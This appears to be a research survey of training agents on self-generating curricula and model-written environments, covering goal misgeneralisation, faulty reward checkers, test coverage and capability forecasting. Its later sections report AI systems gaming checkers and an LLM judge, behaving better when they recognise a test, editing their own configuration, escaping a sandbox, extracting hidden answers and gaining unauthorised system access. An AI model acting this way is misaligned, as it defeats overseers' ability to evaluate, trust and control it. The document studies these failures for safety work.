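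The share of distinguishing levels ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with additional runs that used either none or only distinguishing levels. The researchers compared domain randomisation with two regret-seeking methods, robust PLR and ACCEL, and tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels. They estimated regret in two ways. The practical estimate subtracted the agent's current average return on a level from its highest return so far on that level. The ideal estimate replaced that highest return with the best possible return, which a path-finding algorithm could calculate in these small mazes.

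With domain randomisation, agents in the corner and key games learned the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the dish game, 1 per cent was enough. The published settings imply that each run of the corner game used roughly 1.6 million mazes, so at 1 per cent the agent would have met about 16,000 mazes with randomly placed cheese and still learned to go to the corner. CoinRun needed only 2 per cent, so the share of distinguishing levels is not enough on its own to predict which goal an agent will learn.

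The regret-seeking methods usually replayed distinguishing levels far more often than they had drawn them. In the corner game, they all learned the right goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with even fewer. ACCEL with the ideal estimate was robust in all three games at every share above zero. The regret-seeking methods took about twice as long to run, because they also play levels only to score them, but the extra time did not explain the whole advantage. In the dish game, domain randomisation with 1.5 billion training steps still did worse at the lowest shares than most regret-seeking methods did with 200 million.

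The methods failed in several ways:

- Every method except ACCEL with the ideal estimate had a share of distinguishing levels below which it learned the wrong goal in at least one game, because replay can amplify only what the random source has supplied.
- With the practical estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation in the key game. The agent seldom earned a high return by chance when there were few chests, so its record made those levels look as if they had little regret.
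- When the researchers moved the cheese around a single maze, some agents had blind spots, meaning positions where they failed to collect it.

In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse but not the cheese, so it could make slightly altered copies of distinguishing mazes but could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let the edits move the cheese, the agent learned the right goal even when the random source supplied no distinguishing mazes. But someone had to make the cheese's position adjustable, and a generator can't separate two goals if the difference lies in something it can't change.

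The learned goal also depended on how the maze appeared to the agent. The dish's position occupied six layers of the agent's input and the cheese's only one, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the dish also had only one layer, even domain randomisation was fairly robust with few distinguishing levels.

### Half-solved levels may not reveal the goal

Many generators look for levels that the agent solves about half the time, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this approach in connection with goal misgeneralisation. Judging by the formulas, it may have a problem. Suppose an agent always heads for the corner, and a generator can choose from four mazes. The table ignores discounting.

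| Maze | Success rate | True regret | Best past return minus average | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, easy route | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheese in the corner, hard route | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.25** |
| Cheese elsewhere, sometimes reached by accident | 0.1 | 0.9 | **0.9** | 0.09 |
| Cheese elsewhere, never reached | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |

A generator that uses learnability picks levels with a hard route to the corner. As the agent gets better at reaching corners, the generator finds harder routes, and the curriculum may never correct the agent's goal. The practical regret estimate does better, but only if the agent has already reached the misplaced cheese. An agent that moves almost at random early in training may reach it by luck, but a competent agent that runs straight to the corner may not.

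GenEnv and SPADE both favour tasks that the agent solves about half the time. SPADE's hint gap could help, since a hint that mentions the cheese might raise the agent's return sharply, but the hint gap influences the designer's reward less than the difficulty target does.

### When the generator also writes the reward

The cheese experiments used one reward rule, written by people and correct in every maze. When a language model writes whole environments, it also writes the code that determines whether the agent has succeeded. Liu and colleagues discard SPADE environments that fail syntax or execution checks, but a program can pass both and still reward the wrong result.

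A regret-seeking generator could strengthen the wrong goal. Suppose a task's checker accepts both correct solutions and a shortcut. The agent solves the task properly in 60 per cent of attempts, and the shortcut would work every time. The agent's regret under the checker is therefore 0.4, and it stays above zero until the agent either masters the task or learns the shortcut. If the shortcut is easier, the agent will probably learn it first. The minimax-regret theorem still applies, but to the goal that the checker rewards.

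Not every fault teaches a wrong goal. An impossible task teaches the agent little, but a checker that accepts incorrect work teaches it to produce that work. The worst combination is an impossible task whose checker accepts a shortcut, because then only the shortcut earns any reward.

### How often generated environments are wrong

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6 per cent of tasks in unchecked web environments written by language models were possible to complete. Checking the environments with simple rules or a single language-model review still left serious defects. Agents learned poorly in the unchecked environments because defects in the environments caused many of their failures. They learned better when the environments were verified.

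Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured the opposite error, in which tests accept wrong solutions. One dataset, SWE-smith, contains programming tasks made by inserting bugs into working code, and its developers had trained a coding agent on attempts that passed the tests. Rajan ran 873 of these attempts alongside the reference solutions, and 19.4 per cent behaved differently on a case that the task described. Many of the differences were harmless, such as a change in formatting. A language model reviewed them and classified 6.9 per cent of the 873 attempts as wrong, and estimates based on two reviews ranged from 6.4 to 10.5 per cent. In R2E-Gym, a dataset built from real software changes, the figure was 5.4 per cent. These estimates are rough because no person labelled the cases and the projects were not a random sample.

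The number of exploitable tasks also depends on which model is looking for flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 found wrong solutions that passed the tests in 22.4 per cent of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. With the same tests and instructions, the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8 per cent on average. A checker that is adequate early in training may therefore become inadequate as the agent improves. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports exploitable checkers in 22 per cent of 1,860 command-line tasks on which three leading models were asked to cheat. Automated repair sharply reduced such cheating but did not eliminate it.

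These searches show what flaws a model can find when asked to cheat, and an ordinary agent in training might not find the same ones. But *Gaia2* (2026) reports that an agent learned during reinforcement learning to produce output that made a language-model judge accept failed attempts. The researchers noticed the behaviour and stopped it by adding another check.

Asking a language model to write better tests doesn't reliably solve the problem. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write new tests to block known wrong solutions, and 61.9 per cent of the new tests rejected the reference solution. Running each new test on a trusted solution catches this mistake, but an environment invented from scratch may have no trusted solution.

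People can't read all the code either. The 1,000 environments in Agent World Model contain nearly two million lines of code, and a generator that keeps working during training adds more. Reading a random sample of the generated levels would show roughly what share have faulty checkers. But the share of training spent on those levels could be much higher, because a generator that replays high-regret levels may repeat the faulty ones many times, as it repeated the mazes with misplaced cheese.

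### From reward hacking to broader misalignment

A model that learns to cheat on faulty programming tasks might also behave badly on other tasks, which is called broader misalignment. Rajan cites research in which reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalised in this way. The AI company Anthropic published a study of this question in November 2025, but it did not test a generator that evolves together with the agent, so it doesn't show whether such a generator makes broader misalignment more or less likely.

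Faulty tests may also do little damage to ordinary performance. Rajan mentions an experiment on whether leaky tests harm training, which found a difference of only 0.20 points on held-out programming problems. But two agents can have the same score and different goals, as CoinRun showed, so this result doesn't show whether leaky tests change the goal an agent learns.

### What the outcome depends on

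A generator is most likely to make the learned goal more predictable when people supply a reliable reward and the generator changes only the levels. The generator must also be able to produce levels where agents with different goals would behave differently, and identify those levels using a score close to true regret. XLand meets the first condition, but its filter rejects tasks on which the agent does no better than random play, so it could discard the tasks that would reveal a wrong goal.

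The learned goal is likely to become less predictable when the generator writes its own checkers, the agent is good at finding flaws in them, and the reward is not independently tested. Executable environments offer some protection if developers have trusted solutions to run through the checkers. When another model judges success, as in SIMA 2's training loop, developers need separate evidence that the judge is right.

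A regret-seeking generator has an advantage over inspection because nobody needs to think of the rival goal beforehand. In the cheese mazes, training on a high-regret level discourages the agent from going to the corner whether or not anyone suspected it of doing so. Developers who save every level can later count how often the cheese was elsewhere, but they will only think to do this if they already suspect that the agent's goal is the corner.

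## Can tests cover what such an agent has learned?

Tests have much the same limitation as saved levels. A tester has to choose the situations, or a program that samples them, and learns nothing directly about the rest. Evaluation coverage is the share of relevant situations that a set of tests samples. For an agent at work, we can weight each kind of situation by how often it comes up. If an agent meets locked doors in 1 per cent of its work and none of the tests could include one, coverage is at most 99 per cent.

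### What 3,000 clean tests prove

Suppose an agent passes 3,000 tests drawn independently at random from one fixed distribution. An agent that failed 0.1 per cent of the time would get through that many with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. We can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate on that distribution is no higher than about 0.1 per cent. (For other numbers of tests, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number.)

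Suppose also that 1 per cent of real use falls in a region the tests never sample, while the other 99 per cent looks just like the tests. The clean record is consistent with an agent that fails every time in that region, so the worst case is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 1.1%

which is eleven times the limit for the tested distribution. With coverage c and a tested limit of ε, the general formula is cε + (1 − c).

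| Tests passed without a failure | Worst case at 100% coverage | At 99% coverage | At 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

Once a tester has run a few thousand tests, more tests of the same kind hardly help. Raising coverage from 90 to 99 per cent helps far more than running a hundred times as many tests.

These figures are limits, not estimates, because the agent may well cope with locked doors. The tests can't show whether it does. They can't show the value of c either, because a sample gives no information about situations it could never have included. Testers have to estimate c from other evidence, such as records of real use.

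Random tests can also miss rare situations within the tested distribution, just as a sample of real levels can miss a rare hazard. This matters little unless the situation is more common in use than in the tests, or even one failure would do serious harm.

A responsive generator may also leave different gaps in each run, as with the corridors and rooms, so a test set that worked well for one agent may work poorly for the next.

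### Hand-made levels

People can build test levels that a generator would seldom produce, as Dennis and colleagues did for PAIRED. Besides two simple layouts that varied the number of wall blocks, their tests included Four Rooms, which used a normal number of blocks in a pattern that random placement would rarely create. The other three, 16 Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, were designed by hand to require long and difficult routes. They chose their training settings using validation environments instead of the test mazes, which makes the scores more trustworthy.

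The drawback of this approach is the small number of levels. Fifty attempts at Labyrinth measure performance on Labyrinth fairly well but provide little information about other mazes. Even six mazes drawn at random would have a 74 per cent chance of missing a weakness that affects one maze in twenty. Carefully designed mazes may do better, but only if the designer guesses correctly where the agent is weak.

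### Held-out tasks scored against a reference

XLand's program can assemble far more test tasks than anyone could build by hand. Stooke and colleagues kept some tasks out of training, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. One agent had trained on 700,000 games without playing capture the flag, yet it could fetch its opponent's cube and bring it back to its own base.

Raw scores are hard to compare across tasks, because some goals can easily be satisfied for most of a game and others only for a moment. Stooke and colleagues therefore normalised the score on each task and looked at percentiles of the results instead of a single average. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 on nine tasks and 0 on the tenth, while another scores 0.8 on all ten. The averages are 0.81 and 0.80, but the lower percentiles show that the first agent failed a task completely.

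The best possible score on most XLand tasks is unknown, so agents are scored relative to the best result so far, which each new generation of agents can change. In a hypothetical example, the best agent so far earns 100 on a task and a new agent earns 90, for a normalised score of 0.9. If 600 were possible, the new agent would be earning only 15 per cent of the maximum. The normalised score would not reveal a weakness shared by every agent in the population. It can also hide progress. If the best score later rises to 300 and the new agent improves to 150, its normalised score falls to 0.5.

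### The worst few per cent

Averages and hand-made mazes are both poor tests of the claim that an agent copes with the worst level it could meet. Rutherford and colleagues proposed a more direct test of that claim:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels that are known to be solvable.
2. Have the agent play each one ten times.
3. Pick out the α per cent of levels on which it did worst.
4. Have it play those levels again, and report the average success rate in the new attempts.

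In finance, a similar average over the worst outcomes is called conditional value at risk.

The replay in step 4 is essential because some levels will look bad through luck. Suppose an agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on every one of 10,000 levels. In the 1 per cent of levels with the worst results, it would have succeeded in only about 43 per cent of its first ten attempts. In new attempts at those levels, its success rate would return to about 80 per cent.

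This score showed differences that other tests had missed. In simulated navigation with a single robot, all the training methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but agents trained on high-learnability levels did better on their worst levels. In a grid maze, most methods did about equally well on hand-designed tests, but the learnability method again did clearly better on the worst levels.

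Rutherford and colleagues also compared methods level by level. They counted, for example, how many levels one method solved 90 per cent of the time and another solved only 20 per cent of the time. This comparison can show whether two training runs left the same weaknesses, which equal overall scores cannot show.

Worst-case scoring still depends on the program that draws the levels. A kind of level that appears once in 100,000 draws has a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 10,000. The method also needs a way to confirm that a level can be solved, which is simple for a maze but often impossible for a program that a language model has written.

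### A second generator

Testers could also freeze the agent and use a different generator to search for its weaknesses. They might train a new adversary against it, or use a different language model to write the test programs.

The benefit depends on whether the two generators miss the same situations. If each misses 10 per cent of the situations that matter, both will miss 1 per cent if their omissions are independent and 10 per cent if they are identical. For two language models trained on much the same text and given similar prompts, the figure could be closer to 10 per cent. But changing the model can make a large difference. In Rajan's search for faulty programming tests, a newer Claude model found exploitable flaws in more than twice as many tasks as an older one.

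Some gaps will remain whichever generator is used. If neither generator can move the cheese out of the corner, their levels can't show whether the mouse is looking for the cheese or the corner. A generator designed to find failures also doesn't measure how common they are. If an agent fails 20 of 1,000 levels chosen to make it fail, each failure is worth investigating, but the 2 per cent rate doesn't estimate how often the agent would fail on levels that weren't chosen this way.

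Testers can look for some gaps without running the agent. Li and colleagues sort environments by eight attributes, such as how much of the situation the agent can see, whether chance affects the outcome and how many agents take part. They find existing environments poorly suited to settings with several agents. A tester filling in such a list would notice that gap straight away, whereas no number of single-agent tests would reveal it. However, the list can't reveal gaps in attributes that nobody thought to include.

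### Tests from the training generator

The easiest way to get a test set is to use the generator that supplied the training levels. These tests measure how well the agent has learned to handle the kinds of levels the generator produces, but they have the same gaps as the training. If the generator never produces a level with a locked door, the agent neither practises on one nor is tested on one, so the tests miss the situations for which it is least prepared. The generator's mistakes also carry over to the tests. If its checkers accept a shortcut during training, they will accept it in the tests, and an agent that always takes the shortcut will get full marks.

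If the generator is still responding to the agent, test scores may stay near 50 per cent as the agent improves, just as training scores can.

Tests from a repetitive generator may also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If 3,000 tests came in runs of 41 identical tasks, like the repeated mazes that Liu and colleagues found, they would amount to about 73 independent tests. If the agent passed them all, the upper bound on its failure rate would then be about 4 per cent, not 0.1 per cent.

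### Drift towards public benchmarks

Public benchmarks may have the same gaps as the generated training tasks, even though other people write them. Developers judge their generators by benchmark scores, so they have a reason to prefer generators whose tasks resemble the benchmarks.

SPADE's experiments with software tools illustrate how this can happen. Liu and colleagues did not show the designer any benchmark tasks or data, but their prompt asked for the type of task that the benchmarks use, with simulated tools, a database behind them and a check after each instruction. They report that the largest model gained more on benchmarks that were more similar to the generated environments. It gained 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, the closest match, 5.7 on BFCL and 3.6 on τ²-bench.

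With only three benchmarks, the pattern is suggestive at best. The order was the same for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the 4-billion-parameter model gained more on BFCL than on ACEBench-Agent. The gains are real improvements at tasks of this kind, but it is unclear how much of the improvement would remain if the format changed. Researchers could test this by rewriting the same bookings and refunds for an unfamiliar interface, with the information in documents instead of a database, and comparing the scores.

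### World models as test worlds

With a world model, testers can try an agent in situations that would be expensive or dangerous to set up. In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) put their SIMA agent in a scene it had not seen in training, with a red door and a blue door, and asked it to open each in turn. Genie 2 can also start many attempts from the same frame, so a tester can change the instruction and keep everything else the same.

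The announcement gives examples but no success rates, and doesn't compare the results with those in an ordinary game. Parker-Holder and colleagues also used SIMA to test Genie 2, by sending the agent behind a house to see whether the scene stayed consistent. When an agent and a simulator test each other, either could be the cause of a failure. In one of the outtakes, a ghost appears in a garden while the player does nothing.

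Robotics provides much better evidence, because researchers can repeat a simulated test with a real robot. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google's Veo 2 video model to predict what four cameras around a two-armed robot would see as its arms moved. The robot's policy computes its next movements from the predicted images, the video model generates the images that would follow, and the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

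The researchers compared eight versions of the policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They made 80 combinations by varying the objects' positions and the wording of the instructions, which included misspellings and Spanish. They also ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and simulated and real success rates rose together, but the simulated rates were consistently lower.

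To test unfamiliar situations, Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to change the starting scene, then built matching scenes in the real world. They added soft toys, coloured cloths or new objects for the robot to pick up. For the best version of the policy, the simulator correctly predicted that soft toys would hurt performance least, cloths more and new objects most. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.86, but this figure is imprecise because it was calculated from only a handful of conditions.

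They also measured ranking errors. For each condition, they took the largest difference in real success rate between it and any condition the simulator ranked on the wrong side of it, then averaged these differences across all conditions. If three conditions had real success rates of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the simulator swapped the last two, the result would be (0 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.07. The study's figure was 0.06, so any swaps involved conditions with similar success rates.

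A simulator can rank agents correctly without showing that any of them is safe. If simulated success rates for three agents were 20, 30 and 40 per cent and the real ones were 50, 65 and 80, the ranking and the correlation would both be perfect, but every prediction would be at least 30 points too low. The Veo simulator can therefore help developers choose between versions, but it can't support a claim that a robot fails less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

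The simulator was also useful for finding particular failures. When asked to put a pink brush in a bowl, the best policy reached for a familiar banana instead. In a search for dangerous behaviour, the robot touched a person's hand when told "Quick, grab the red block!" and shut a laptop's lid on a pair of scissors when told to close the laptop. The researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour, which confirms the dangers found in simulation. To estimate how many the simulator missed, they would also have to rebuild scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

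The simulator handles contact with small objects poorly, and in one video an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is holding something else. Eight seconds is also too short for most household jobs.

Another reason not to extend these results to agents that train inside world models is that the robot policies learned from demonstrations on real robots, so they never had a chance to exploit the simulator's errors. An agent that had learned to make a locked door vanish by looking away would pass a test in the same simulator. Testing it in a different world model would help only if that model made different mistakes.

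### When a certificate expires

Each of these methods examines an agent at one moment. Sheth and colleagues argue that for open-ended systems, safety is a property that changes over time, so that nobody can establish it once and for all. They write the estimated risk of a future artifact A_{t′} as

R_t(A_{t′}) = E[h(A_{t′}) | M_t]

where h is the harm the artifact would do and M_t is what the observer knows at time t. The artifact counts as acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than a threshold ε. Certification fails if there are times t < t′ < t* with

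R_t(A_{t′}) ≤ ε and R_t(A_{t*}) > ε

In other words, an acceptable version is followed by an unacceptable one. They give a similar condition for how well an artifact matches human values.

The condition describes a failure but doesn't prove that one will occur. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that the version about values doesn't follow from their definition of open-endedness. The formula also leaves out what may be the most worrying case, in which the observer doesn't foresee the risk. Both of its estimates use what the observer knows at time t, so it covers only cases where the observer can already see that the later artifact would be too risky. For example, a tester might examine version 10, estimate a risk of 0.5 per cent for version 50, and discover only when version 50 exists that the risk is 3 per cent.

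Results from training runs support the basic concern. The versions of SPADE without memory or outside documents, which peaked early, later scored below the untrained model on some tests. Agents can also change quickly. Stooke and colleagues found that 100 million further training steps on a new task, about half an hour of computing, could drastically improve an XLand agent's performance on it. A test result from before that training would be a poor guide to the agent afterwards.

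Developers can test an agent repeatedly as it trains, but each version then needs more tests. Suppose they run 3,000 tests on each of 20 successive versions, and every version fails 0.1 per cent of the time. Each version has a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, so the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. To reduce that chance to 5 per cent, they would need about 6,000 tests per version, or 120,000 in all.

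The argument is much weaker for a frozen agent, whose weights no longer change. If its instructions, memory and tools also stay the same, last month's test results still describe how it behaves in the situations tested. Its certificate can then become outdated only if the world or its users change. For example, if the untested share of its work grows from 1 to 5 per cent, the worst-case failure rate after 3,000 clean tests rises from 1.1 to 5.1 per cent.

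Frozen weights alone don't guarantee this stability. Sheth and colleagues describe a report that an agent running on OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the agent's own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. A certificate for such a system would have to specify the configuration, memory and tools as well as the model, and it would lapse when any of them changed.

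### Agents that recognise a test

The arithmetic so far assumes that an agent behaves the same way in tests as in use. Language models can often tell the two apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to classify them. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Both found tests easier to recognise in transcripts of agents at work than in ordinary chats.

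There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be undergoing a test. The experiments indicated that this awareness itself made covert actions less frequent, so the tests would have made the models look more trustworthy than they were.

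If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, a clean record could put almost no limit on its failure rate in real use, and c in the earlier formula would be close to zero. Generated test worlds may make recognition easier, because a ghost in a garden or an object that appears from nowhere is a sign that the scene isn't real. Programs from one generator may also share a recognisable style, and an agent that practised on thousands of them might treat a test in that style as more training. Neither of these two studies examined whether training in generated environments has this effect. Researchers could check by giving an agent the same task twice, once in the generator's usual style and once written like a real user's request, and comparing what it does.

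## Can dangerous capabilities be forecast when the curriculum writes itself?

Tests measure what an existing agent can do, but stronger security or a new monitoring system can take months to build, so developers also need to estimate what their next model will be able to do. They can extrapolate a trend from earlier models, or test saved versions of a model while it trains. Extrapolation relies on training continuing much as before, and occasional testing relies on little changing between tests. A generator that responds to the agent can upset both conditions, because it can change what the agent practises without anyone deciding that it should.

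### Thresholds for extra safeguards

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could introduce unprecedented ones. The company tracks both levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

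A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development, so the developer can't wait until the model is finished to test it. If a model becomes Critical halfway through a training run and nobody foresaw it, the safeguards may not be ready.

### Extrapolating from compute and from time

Developers can use small training runs to predict a larger one. Suppose an agent fails 40 per cent of a set of tasks after a small run, and 28 per cent after a run with four times as much compute, which is the amount of computation used in training. If the failure rate follows a power law,

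failure rate = a × C^(−b)

where C is compute and a and b are constants, then every fourfold increase in compute multiplies the failure rate by 0.7. The next fourfold increase should bring it down to about 20 per cent.

Outsiders seldom know how much compute went into a model, so they often plot ability against time instead. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, does this for cybersecurity. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, a model's time horizon is the length of task on which it succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The length of a task is the time a human expert would need for it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

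H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the doubling time d was 8 months. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Models that can manage 16-minute tasks would take about 39 months to reach eight-hour tasks on the older estimate and 23 months on the newer one. If the newer estimate is right, a developer who needs 18 months to prepare but trusts the older one would wait 21 months before starting and finish 16 months too late.

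AISI also checked how much the newer estimate depended on any single model. Leaving one model out gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or 20 to 25 months in the example. That range is much narrower than the revision AISI had just made, because the check measures how well the data determine the past trend, not whether the trend will last. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction.

### Tests during training

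Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as it trains. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that developers' policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after release. If the tests run on a checkpoint include the relevant tasks, they measure what the agent has learned so far without depending on any theory about the curriculum.

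The weakness is the time between tests. Anthropic has committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the safety policy the company adopted in 2026. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, models' time horizons would grow by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 between reports.

Ability can also jump between two checkpoints of the same model. AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. The newer version completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. It completed a second simulated attack, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

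Tests can miss things for the reasons given in the previous section, and sometimes people discover the gaps only by using the model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which staff saw failures that the pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored access.

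### What a change in the task mix can do

An extrapolation has one quantity on the horizontal axis, such as compute or time, and assumes that everything else, including the mix of training tasks, stays the same or keeps changing at its usual pace.

METR stated a similar assumption when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It judged the model a low-risk improvement, in line with the existing trend, with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". (Affordances are what a model can access and do.) A curriculum that writes itself could change the training incentives even if the developers' code stays the same.

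Suppose a forecaster expects 1 per cent of 10 million training episodes, or 100,000, to exercise a risky skill such as breaking into a protected computer. But the agent solves about half of these tasks, so the generator scores them highly for learnability and keeps producing more. By the end of the run, they make up 20 per cent of all episodes, or 2 million, which is 20 times what the forecaster expected.

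How much the agent gains depends on how quickly it learns. The table is based on the assumption that the failure rate on any skill is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes spent on it.

| | Expected mix | Generator's mix |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes on the risky skill | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Success rate on the risky skill | 20% | **82%** |
| Episodes on everything else | 9,900,000 | 8,000,000 |
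| Success rate on everything else | 90% | 89% |

If one test in a hundred measures the risky skill, the agent's average score falls from 89.3 to 88.8 per cent. A forecaster who watched only the average would conclude that the run had gone slightly worse than planned.

The shift could also leave the agent with less practice than expected. And the example treats skills as separate, which they may not be. A language model that practises ordinary programming probably gets better at breaking into computers too, so the number of episodes labelled as risky may matter less than it appears to from the table.

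Anthropic has direct evidence that the choice of environments can change a large model's behaviour. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 of its own training environments that models had exploited or reviewers had found to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attacked other simulated systems. It also tried to satisfy a grader by giving advice on making bioweapons. The model misbehaved less before this training.

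Anthropic picked these environments because they were flawed, and the experiment measured what the model was willing to do rather than what it could do. But a forecaster who knew only how much compute the extra training used would have had no reason to expect such a change.

### Trends that held

Training with an adaptive curriculum can still give predictable results. Bauer and colleagues found scaling laws for AdA, the XLand agent that learns hidden rules by trial and error. Its test performance improved predictably with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks. Because the curriculum adapted to the agent, a stronger agent would have trained on a somewhat different mix of tasks from a weaker one. Someone who had seen the smaller agents' results could still have made a sensible guess about the larger ones.

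These curves describe performance across many tasks and don't show how large an agent would have to be to solve the tool-use task that AdA failed to solve. Liu and colleagues reported that SPADE's lead over fixed environments also grew with model size, but they tested only three sizes, which are too few to establish a curve.

The best evidence that the largest models improve steadily comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes it, finds that the highest score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Companies changed their training a good deal in that time. By spring 2026, for instance, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. If such changes made overall progress erratic, the highest score should have departed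 from a straight line.

However, the line for models without step-by-step reasoning rose by only 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended that line from September 2024 would have been 16 points too low two years later. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The trend has therefore been steady under newer training methods, but forecasters who relied on the older trend had little warning of the change.

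### Trends that broke

AISI's shorter estimate of the doubling time held for only a few months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either of AISI's estimates had implied. AISI is unsure whether the two models are exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

The size of the jump is also uncertain, because the tests were nearly too easy for the models. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. A model could get that result with a horizon of 15 hours or 150. The simulated network attacks are separate evidence that the improvement was real, but they don't measure it in hours.

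METR had a different problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. It measures the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, but METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The measured horizon depends on how the evaluators score such attempts:

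| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the tests' reliable range |

AISI calculates from METR's earlier results that the length of tasks models complete 80 per cent of the time doubles every 4.2 months. At that rate, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about 19 months. A forecaster couldn't tell from this measurement whether GPT-5.6 Sol was on the trend or far above it.

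METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This may well be the best judgement available when a measurement fails, but it relies partly on the trend to decide whether a model has departed from it.

A smooth overall measure can also leave particular abilities unpredictable. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict held-out text and code. The measure, log-perplexity, is

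L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each of the N tokens that actually came next. Lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives a score of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and reports that major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared below 0.8. Pachocki wrote that nobody could easily have told in advance which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

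Log-perplexity measures pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of existing data. Particular abilities would therefore be hard to foresee even if developers stopped using generators that adapt to the model.

None of these organisations attributes its surprises to environments that evolve with the model. Epoch AI points to reasoning models and reinforcement learning in general, AISI gives no cause, and METR's uncertainty came from cheating. The surprises are good evidence that forecasts about the largest models can be badly wrong, but not that self-generated curricula were the cause.

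### Pauses and reviews of training

When forecasts are unreliable, developers can slow or stop training while they check what is happening. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task didn't mention one. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before the habit appeared and changed the environments that had caused it.

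In April, the company froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, when flawed environments were arriving faster than staff could deal with them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of its environments for exploitable rewards, broken tasks or faulty settings. In August, after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, it reported a further pause of several weeks for higher-risk environments. By then most training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for manual review.

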